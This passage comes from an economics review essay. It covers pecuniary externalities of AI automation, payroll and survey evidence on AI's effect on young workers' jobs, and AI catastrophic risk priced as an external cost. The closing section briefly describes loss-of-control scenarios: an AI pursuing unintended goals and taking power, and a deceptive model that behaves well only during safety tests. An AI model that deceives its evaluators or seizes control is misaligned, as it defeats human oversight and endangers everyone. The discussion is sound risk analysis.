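A more basic problem with the model is that the firms' loss is a pecuniary externality rather than a real one. Suppose each of the ten firms has 100 tasks, and each task produces one unit whether a person or an AI does it. When firms automate 66.5% of tasks, customers spend about 233 less in total. Output is still 1,000 units, and in the model the price falls until all of it sells. The 233 that the firms lose is money their customers save on the same 1,000 units.

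The joint optimum of 35% counts the firms' loss and leaves out the customers' gain. If both count, they cancel, and what remains is the comparison between the cost of the AI and the value of what the worker does next. In the example, the AI costs 0.30 and the worker recovers 0.30. If all of that comes from new work, automating a task breaks even before integration costs and loses money after them. There can still be too much automation, then, but lost consumer spending is not the reason. (The paper concedes part of this where it discusses more productive AI, noting that its measure of welfare follows money and so understates what people gain from lower prices.)

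Lost spending causes real waste if prices do not fall. Shops that cannot sell their goods at the old price order less and lay off staff, who then spend less. Demand falls this way in an ordinary recession, and central banks and governments try to counter it. None of the paper's extensions includes a central bank. Government support enters either as part of η or as a fixed amount of extra spending, which leaves the excess automation unchanged.

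A response that grows with the loss could eliminate the excess automation. Suppose the central bank cuts interest rates whenever layoffs reduce spending, and fully restores total spending. Automating one more task then doesn't reduce other firms' sales. Each firm automates up to s/k, or 70% of its tasks, which is slightly more than before, but 70% is now also the joint optimum. A real central bank would restore spending imperfectly and with a delay, and would have trouble doing so when interest rates are already close to zero. It also cannot direct spending to the firms or towns that lost it.

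Critics raised similar objections to an earlier, more dramatic story of AI destroying consumer demand, a post by the firm Citrini Research. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, an essay from the newsletter Economic Forces, treats the story as an old error that basic price theory rules out. A reply carried by Finviz argues that income from AI "must accrue to someone, who is likely to spend it", and adds that the Federal Reserve has room to cut rates. Neither piece responds directly to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose model does not need total spending to collapse. But the objection applies to any version of the argument in which the money that firms save leaves the economy.

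*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* argues that rich owners may already consume as much as they want. If automation moves income to them from workers who would have spent it, demand can fall far enough to shrink the economy. Owners might invest the money instead, but firms have less reason to expand when few people are buying.

For now, the AI boom is adding to demand. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, estimate a model in which firms must spend heavily on reorganisation before a new technology pays off, so inflation rises first and productivity later. In the model, strict control of inflation dampens the boom but hardly slows adoption, even when the technology replaces labour. Loan data from large US banks are consistent with the model. Since early 2023, investment credit has grown about 6% more for firms in industries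 supplying the AI build-out than for the same banks' other borrowers, although their interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. These findings describe the investment phase, and demand could look quite different once the building slows and any layoffs have happened.

### One sector, or one region with two outcomes

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider it cautious to model a single sector, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But a single-sector model also leaves out gains, since money that an agency pays for AI or distributes to its shareholders becomes income in other industries or countries. Adding sectors could therefore make the net loss larger or smaller.

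*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), the closest scholarly reply, takes up this leakage. It models a region whose service firms, such as law offices and design studios, all use AI already. Each firm either keeps a team of specialists to work with the AI or lets the AI take over much of their work. Clients pay more for the team's work, so the firm keeps more of every dollar of sales, but it has to pay salaries even when business is slow. An automated firm pays for AI as orders come in, and those fees leave the region.

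Suppose a team lets a firm keep an extra 20 cents of each dollar of sales and adds 100,000 a year to its payroll. The team pays for itself if sales exceed 500,000. If every firm keeps its team, each firm sells 540,000, and its team brings in 108,000. If they all automate, and the workers had been spending 80% of their pay locally, each firm's sales fall by 80,000 to 460,000. A team would then bring in 92,000, less than it costs. In both cases, no firm gains by changing its choice alone, but all the firms earn more when they all keep their teams.

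In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so the tax has to stay for as long as displaced workers lose income. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a temporary policy is enough. Automated firms pay into a fund that goes directly to firms with teams, much as carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles in California buy credits from those that sell more. Once every firm has rebuilt its team, the payments stop and firms keep their teams without them. But rebuilding is costly, so if too few firms still have teams, it is better to let the rest automate too.

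Flexible wages narrow the range of conditions in which both outcomes exist, but do not eliminate it if enough people would stop working when pay falls. Local ownership can widen the range, because AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms. Lower prices do not cancel the loss here either, because competition from a generic AI service fixes the price of a given quality. But Banerjee and Wang count only the welfare of the region's residents and firm owners. For the world as a whole, the part of the fees that the AI supplier keeps as profit is not a loss.

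### What evidence would show it happening

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall while firms make mass layoffs, because technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They expect the effect to be strongest in industries where many firms compete and AI is capable, and propose starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Falling profits alone would be weak evidence, because rivals that adopt the same technology often compete the savings away by lowering prices, even when there is no shortage of demand.

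Sales at businesses that have not automated would be more informative. If AI layoffs hit one city much harder than a similar one, card payments could show whether its cafés and garages lose sales, and how much they lose per dismissed worker. That would measure ℓ for the city, and the fees that local firms pay for AI would show how much money leaves it. A fall in local sales would not prove a national loss, because the spending might have moved to wherever shareholders and AI companies' staff live. Proving a national loss would require national figures showing that the spending had not just moved, at a time when the central bank was unable or unwilling to make up the difference.

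A second test would compare how much firms with different market shares automate. The model implies that a firm with half of a market holds back more on automation than one with a tenth of it, if both would save the same amount per task and their workers are also their customers. But large firms can spread the cost of installing AI over more work, which encourages them to automate more, so researchers would need records of each firm's installation costs as well as its market share. No such test exists yet, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have so far been too few and too slow for the effect on profits to show.

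## How many jobs AI has cost and who has lost them

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026. However, economists can see that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do, such as programming and customer service. They disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI and how many jobs it amounts to.

### What a 4% unemployment rate leaves out

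The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but its unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0% (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 1,000 people are working or looking and 40 of them have no job, the rate is 4.0%. If 10 of those 40 stop looking, the rate drops to 30 out of 990, or 3.0%, even though nobody has found a job.

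Something like this happened in November, when the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about 178,000. Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) points to immigration policy and the retirement of the baby boomers, so AI need not be the reason.

The rate also does not show how hard it is to find a job. Employers are laying off few people, and the number fell by 90,000, to 1.5 million, in the latest survey Inquisitr cites. But people unemployed in November had been looking for work for an average of 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021.

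Unemployment figures also count all jobs the same. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, interviewed Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering in May and had by then sent about 450 applications, with about 19 interviews and no offers. She counts as unemployed while she keeps applying, but if she took a job in a café, she would count as employed, just as she would if a firm hired her as a data analyst.

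National job totals combine gains and losses, so AI could be destroying office jobs and creating construction jobs with little effect on overall employment. In November, manufacturers added 13,000 jobs and construction firms added 8,000, partly because of the boom in AI investment.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms that together employ over 26 million people. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

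They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the two exposed groups as in the others, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. They had 89, or 19% fewer. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

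That doesn't mean 19% of young people lost their jobs. The sample's figures are as follows for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 |
| Three less exposed groups | 43 | 47 |
| All | 100 | 98 |

Young people's total employment fell by only about 2%. The gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs looks much larger because anyone who switches between the two groups counts twice. Someone who becomes a care assistant instead of a bookkeeper lowers employment in the exposed group by one and raises it in the other by one, though no job has disappeared.

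But the 2% fall understates the loss if young people's employment would otherwise have grown, as it did in every older age group. If it had grown by the sample's average of 6%, there would be 106 young workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 98. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a shortfall of 8 per 100 among them is less than 1% of all jobs in the sample.

Employment of experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Employers hired fewer beginners but did not push more young people out. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly changed.

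The best clue that AI is involved is the link between employment and how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model's help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over. Employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers, in occupations where people mostly work with the model. Higher interest rates or a slump in technology firms would not obviously produce that pattern.

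Employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men because more young women work in the shrinking occupations that are exposed to AI. In occupations with few graduates, the employment gap between more and less exposed work extends to people up to age 30, so experience may protect those workers less.

### Reasons to doubt that AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. They do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Education is the most serious complication, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate to 9 points. In the sample that follows firms only from 2021, the same adjustment cuts the estimate from 19 points to 6, and a difference of that size could be due to chance.

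It is hard to say which estimate is better, because occupations exposed to AI mostly employ graduates. In the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation. If something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate, which adjusts for education, is closer to the truth. But AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

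Timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points, 13 of which only reversed that rise. The reversal can't explain the whole decline, however, because it was complete by November 2022 and employment kept falling for more than three years after that.

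Remote work may also have made firms reluctant to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of junior staff. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted the decline. The two data sets give different results, and neither study establishes the cause.

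The payroll gap is also larger than the gap in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll sample shows a difference of 13 points between the most and least exposed young workers, while the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a difference of about 2 points, which could be zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but not on education, health and public administration. Some of the disagreement may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs.

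### New graduates and the mix of occupations

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, new graduates should be the first to suffer. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied people aged 22 to 25 who had finished a bachelor's degree and left education. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They focused on June to August 2026 and compared those months with earlier summers, because graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree.

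Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in summer 2026, nor did it rise significantly relative to either comparison group. When Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more common.

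The result helps test the claim that 2026 would be the turning point. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, has argued that AI was not good enough before December 2025 to do the jobs that firms were cutting. But the lack of a significant rise doesn't rule out a rise, because the survey includes few people of any one age and occupation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy for such narrow groups. The job market for graduates can also be poor without having suddenly got worse. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026 and calls their job market the most challenging in years.

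If AI also makes it harder for young people without degrees to find work, comparing graduates with them will hide some of the damage. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, instead treats their difficulties as a reason to doubt that AI is behind the weak labour market. Unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, even though those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is a fair argument about the labour market as a whole, but it is less persuasive about particular occupations, since the payroll data show a gap even in exposed jobs that few graduates do.

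The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, the share in occupations exposed to it should shrink. A 2025 Brookings account of the project's first results described a broadly stable labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

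### Slower hiring without dismissals

These findings are compatible if employers are cutting jobs by not filling them. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers, 8 of them under 26, and it stops replacing half of the young ones as they grow older or leave. It now has 4 young programmers and 96 in total. Its payroll records show a 50% fall among the young but only a 4% fall in all programmers, which hardly changes the national mix of occupations. The firm has dismissed nobody, and the four people it would have hired raise unemployment only if they fail to find other work and keep looking.

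People who lose a job also find it harder to get hired. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing jobs at a faster rate. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, likewise found that job-finding fell more among workers whose occupations are highly exposed to AI and quick to adopt it. These workers also switch employers less than before.

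In *Aggregate or Structural?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) tried to estimate how much of the national slowdown this explains. They tracked how the chance of leaving unemployment, either by finding work or by giving up looking, changed from July 2023 to March 2026. It fell most for people with steady work histories in occupations exposed to AI, and they attribute that extra fall to AI. But such people are a small share of the unemployed. They account for at most about a third of the overall decline, and workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half, so most of the slowdown in hiring probably has causes other than AI replacing workers.

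*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a larger estimate from two US organisations, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. That figure includes missing jobs whatever the cause, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI. It is therefore closer to an upper limit on jobs lost to AI than to a best estimate. The actual fall in white-collar employment since April 2023 is about 700,000 jobs, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million.

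There are also weaker signs of layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study of unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in occupations exposed to AI.

### Call centres outside the countries that build AI

US statistics do not count a worker in Manila who answers calls for an American bank. Growth in one country's call centres can also hide a loss of jobs in the industry as a whole.

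Suppose a bank closes a 100-person call centre in Ohio, gives half the calls to a chatbot and sends the rest to 50 new agents in Manila. The world then has 50 fewer call-centre jobs, even though the Philippines has 50 more.

The gain may not last. Once the chatbot can handle the remaining calls, the 50 agents in Manila lose their jobs too, and the savings go to a bank and a developer abroad.

### What losing a job costs in the long run

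Most evidence on how much displaced workers lose comes from mass layoffs unrelated to AI. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left firms in trouble and compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs. Over the long term, the displaced workers lost an average of 25% of their earnings a year. Even those who found new jobs at similar firms lost a great deal.

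Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up earnings losses over 20 years, discounting later years at 5% a year. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

For a worker who earned 60,000, that is a loss of 84,000 in good times and 168,000 in bad ones. By comparison, a firm that saves 40,000 a year by replacing her with AI gains about 500,000 over 20 years at the same discount rate. A firm that saves only 5,000 a year gains about 62,000, less than she loses even in good times. (Part of her loss may be someone else's gain, so not all of it is an external cost, and the figures leave out illness and strain on her family.)

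Nobody knows yet whether workers displaced by AI will lose as much. ChatGPT is only four years old, so no study could have followed them for 20 years, and the payroll study counts jobs rather than tracking the people who leave them. There is some cause for concern, because job-finding has slowed most for people with steady work histories in exposed occupations, who resemble the workers in the older studies.

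If AI lowers demand for the same skill in many occupations at once, as Faivre and Cen think it may, a displaced translator could face a job market as bad as in a deep recession while other people find work easily. The lower figure of 1.4 years may therefore not apply to the translator, even though national unemployment is 4%.

These estimates also don't cover the people AI seems to have affected most so far, graduates who aren't hired and so have no previous salary to lose. The harm to them is a later or lower start to their careers, with less chance to gain the experience that seems to protect older workers.

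### Forecasts of job loss

Most short-term forecasts do not predict mass layoffs. Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, expects unemployment to fall below 4% in 2027 if the current trend in job growth continues, according to Inquisitr. Goldman Sachs expects another year of low hiring and low firing, but thinks the wave of AI layoffs is only delayed, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Sceptics in the same article suggest that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, better AI will not necessarily lead to layoffs soon.

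Fairlie and Wu point out that the heads of AI companies disagree about job losses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most developers use, dismisses the idea that AI reduces jobs as "complete nonsense". All three profit from AI, so none of them is a disinterested forecaster.

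The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different things. Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear while national unemployment stayed near 4%, if the people who would have filled them found other work. In the payroll data, employment growth among young people in less exposed occupations has already made up for most of the decline in exposed ones.

Economic models do not narrow the range much. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* fits a model to US data and describes more than one possible long-run outcome. In one, AI use settles at a stable level, productivity more than triples, and employment ends up 23% lower, with half of that loss in the first five years. In another, AI expands without limit, growth continues, and employment hardly changes. The model does not establish that the 23% loss is the likely outcome.

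Payroll data could reveal a change for the worse before the unemployment rate does. The better evidence would be a rise in the rate at which experienced workers leave exposed jobs, and through June 2026 that rate had fallen. A spread to older workers of the employment gap between the most and least exposed occupations would be weaker evidence. People who weren't hired at 23 in 2023 are now 26, so the gap would move up the age range even if AI replaced no experienced staff. Among people aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen relative to the least exposed fifth by 5 points in one of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' samples and 7 in the other, though only the larger figure is clearly more than chance.

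## Catastrophic risk as an external cost

An AI system that might cause a catastrophe imposes a cost on outsiders even in years when none occurs, just as a factory boiler that might explode does. Economists estimate such costs from what people pay to avoid small risks of death.

Suppose 100,000 car buyers each spend an extra $100 on a feature that removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they spend $10 million, and on average the feature saves one of them. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. US agencies use about that figure when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). By the same reasoning, a company that exposes 100,000 strangers to an additional 1 in 100,000 risk of death each imposes a cost of $10 million as soon as it creates the risk, even if none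 of them dies as a result.

### Misuse and loss of control

One catastrophic risk is misuse, in which people use AI to design a weapon or attack the computers that run hospitals and power grids. Jones imagines that a data centre full of AI systems as capable as the best biochemists could help someone invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox.

The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody meant to give it and people can no longer stop it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) argues that machines can become far better than people at the skills needed to take power, that this may happen fairly soon, and that machines may put other goals ahead of human interests unless developers succeed in giving them goals that suit those interests. Häggström considers the timing the most debatable of these claims.

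*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a simple model to show that an AI system whose goal is only slightly wrong could kill people. In the model, people need two goods, but the AI system in charge of the economy has a goal that includes only the first. Resources used for the second good leave less for the first, so the system cuts the second to the minimum, even if it is fresh water or oxygen.

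Developers' public commitments in 2026 cover both routes. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and for signs of misalignment (goals other than the intended ones), and to let an outside auditor check their controls. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties.

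The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort. Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. These statements are therefore better evidence that developers take the risk seriously than of its size.

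Safety tests do not establish how large the risk is either. The first version of OpenAI's testing framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act without human help. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests covers every situation a released model will encounter, and that a model capable of deception might behave well only during the tests. An evaluator can report that a model failed to build a weapon in 500 attempts, but cannot calculate from that result the probability that civilisation survives the model's release.

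### A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone

Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected cost is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths

or $80 billion at $10 million a life. The dollar figure uses an American value for everyone. Jones points out that $10 million is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year, and people in poorer countries can pay much less to avoid a risk. At $1 million a life, the cost would be $8 billion.

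The larger problem is that estimates of the probability differ widely. Growiec and Prettner collected published guesses of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, which range from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky).

| Chance of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths | Cost at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
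| 1 in a million | Häggström's example | 8,000 | $80 billion |
| 0.38% | A group of "superforecasters" | 30 million | $304 trillion |
| 1% | Jones's baseline | 80 million | $800 trillion |
| 10% | Lower end of what several AI company heads have mentioned | 800 million | $8,000 trillion |

All the costs except the first are larger than the world's annual output, so nobody would actually pay them. The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about tiny risks, and it becomes unreliable for risks so large that people would have to spend most of their income to avoid them. The 10% row supports the conclusion that the cost is enormous, but a government could not set a tax at $8,000 trillion.

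A second dispute is about multiplying a tiny chance by a huge loss. Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies belief in God, and many people suspect that a method leading to that conclusion is flawed. The problem gets worse when future generations count. If Earth could still support 10 million billion future people, an estimate Häggström takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. With larger estimates that include space settlement, even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance would outweigh almost any benefit, and by the same reasoning even crossing a street would be too dangerous. Häggström gives the figure of 8,000 deaths very serious weight but declines to condemn a release on that basis alone.

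This second objection is much weaker at one in a million than at 1 in 10³⁰. A one-in-a-million risk of death is an ordinary risk for each person. At $10 million a life, avoiding it is worth about $10 per person, or $80 billion across 8 billion people, and no individual's calculation involves a gigantic loss. Unlike ordinary risks, this one would kill everyone together, which seems to make it worse, because nobody would be left to mourn, rebuild or have children.

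Small risks also add up over many decisions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI as a whole, since AI might protect people from other dangers. If developers instead accepted a 2% chance with every release, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 releases.

### What developers themselves stand to lose

Some people argue that extinction risk is not an external cost, because extinction would kill the developers too. On this view, developers already have every reason to be careful, so any carelessness must come from ignorance. The remedy would then be research into the danger rather than a tax.

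A developer that shares the risk of a catastrophe still bears only part of it, just as a driver who speeds through a village risks dying in a crash but also endangers people on the pavement. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, whose lives are valued at $10 million each, or $50 billion in total, and its owners hold shares worth $1 trillion.

| | Total at stake | Cost of a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
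| Staff's lives and owners' shares | $1.05 trillion | $1.05 million |
| Everyone's lives | $80,000 trillion | $80 billion |

The company bears about 1/76,000 of the expected cost. If releasing the model a month early earns it $100 million, the company comes out ahead, even though the expected loss to the world is 800 times as large. Counting the lives of a million shareholders as well would raise the company's share to about 1/7,000, and most of them have no say over releases.

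The argument also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. If an engineered virus killed one person in a thousand, 8 million people would die, including on average only 5 of the developer's 5,000 staff. The company might keep most of its customers and share value, so its owners would have even less reason to prevent the disaster.

Still, the objection is partly right. At a risk of 10%, the danger to her own life is reason enough for an engineer to stop. If she carries on, she may well have misjudged the risk, and better information would help her. But if she correctly judged the risk to be one in a million, better information would do less for outsiders, because her bonus could be worth far more to her than her $10 share of the expected cost.

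### Why competition weakens restraint

When several companies are developing AI, each can also tell itself that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. Gan models three companies during what the paper calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The company that arrives first has the best chance of winning a large commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe caused by any of the three destroys the profits of all of them.

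Suppose a company is considering one more month of delay. Waiting costs it 0.25% of its expected profit because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because its chance of the prize falls. In return, the danger from its own system falls, but the company counts only a third of that benefit, since the other two thirds go to its rivals. It therefore accepts the delay only if

one third of the reduction in danger ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%

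which means that a month has to reduce the danger by at least 8.25 percentage points. If one rule slowed all three equally, none would lose ground in the contest and they would count the whole benefit, so a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. (These points measure hazard added up over time, which at high levels is larger than the probability of catastrophe.)

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
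|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at the other two | differs by company | 57% |
| No advantage from arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. More competitors make things worse in most of Gan's cases. Two companies would take nearly 28 months with a 53% risk, while four would take less than 15 months with an 81% risk. Requiring every company to devote five times as much of its computing power to safety would reduce the racing risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies would use the extra safety to go faster.

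Gan's model assumes the 75% risk rather than estimating it. Gan took the number from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. The result also depends on safety research making progress in the extra months. If it did not, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

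Even the common rule is too lax from an outsider's point of view, because it maximises the companies' joint profit. The remaining 6% risk is what three companies would choose together if they counted all their own losses and nobody else's.

Fudenberg and Koh provide the best support for the shared-risk objection. In their model, two companies can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that chance is low, both race. If it is high, holding back is the only stable outcome among the simple strategies Fudenberg and Koh compare, even without government involvement. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Holding back also becomes harder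 when companies can hide their progress, since one can build a lead before its rival notices.

The threshold for restraint can be very high. In the model's simplest case, racing forever earns the two companies more than keeping pace with safety as long as

annual chance of disaster < (1 − g) × growth

where growth is how fast their profits rise if both race, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold is 0.5 × 20% = 10% a year. Two companies that trusted each other completely would still prefer to race at any lower risk. A 5% yearly chance of killing everyone would cost 400 million expected lives, and the profit calculation would tell them to continue.

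### Weighing faster growth against extinction

Outsiders may gain from AI as well as being endangered by it, so a fair account of the risk has to include faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run a technology that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a fixed yearly chance of ending the world. In the model, one more year is worth it as long as

risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year

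with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the average American that value is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is roughly $40,000. At a risk of 1%, the cost is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when the value of a year reaches 10. At a risk of 2%, the cost is already 12%, and they should never start.

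How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists express with a number, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit, while at γ = 2 or 3, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed level, however rich people become.

| γ | Years of use at a 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction | At a 2% yearly risk |
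|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | Never start |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | Never start |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | Never start |

Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up", and the table shows how much the results depend on them. The most important exception is medicine. If AI also lengthens lives, people can reasonably accept larger risks even when γ is high, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

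Growiec and Prettner compare two futures for a planner acting on humanity's behalf. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over running the economy, which either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow by 30% a year indefinitely. With γ = 1.5 and a 3% yearly discount on future wellbeing, the planner accepts the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. At γ = 1, the limit is 45%.

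The low figure depends heavily on an assumption about how good life already is. In the model, a life at bare subsistence is worth no more than death, and C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 2(√C − 1) years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's results fit a C of about 47,000, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. At that level, people are already so close to the model's maximum well-being that they have almost nothing to gain from growth. If C is 16, which gives Jones's value of 6, the same formulas raise the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

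That difference could change the decision. Growiec and Prettner report that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have put the risk at about 10 to 25%. That whole range is far above 0.28%, but part of it is below 16%.

In both models, everyone shares in the growth. Jones notes that poor people would accept more risk than rich people because extra consumption is worth more to them, but this holds only if they receive it. A translator who loses her job and receives none of the gains faces the same chance of extinction without any benefit in return.

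### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A society that has decided to build advanced AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones compares this choice with the response to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP because of a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The baseline assumes that the chance of extinction within ten years is 1%, that half of this risk is avoidable, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. On those assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation counts only the lives of people alive today.

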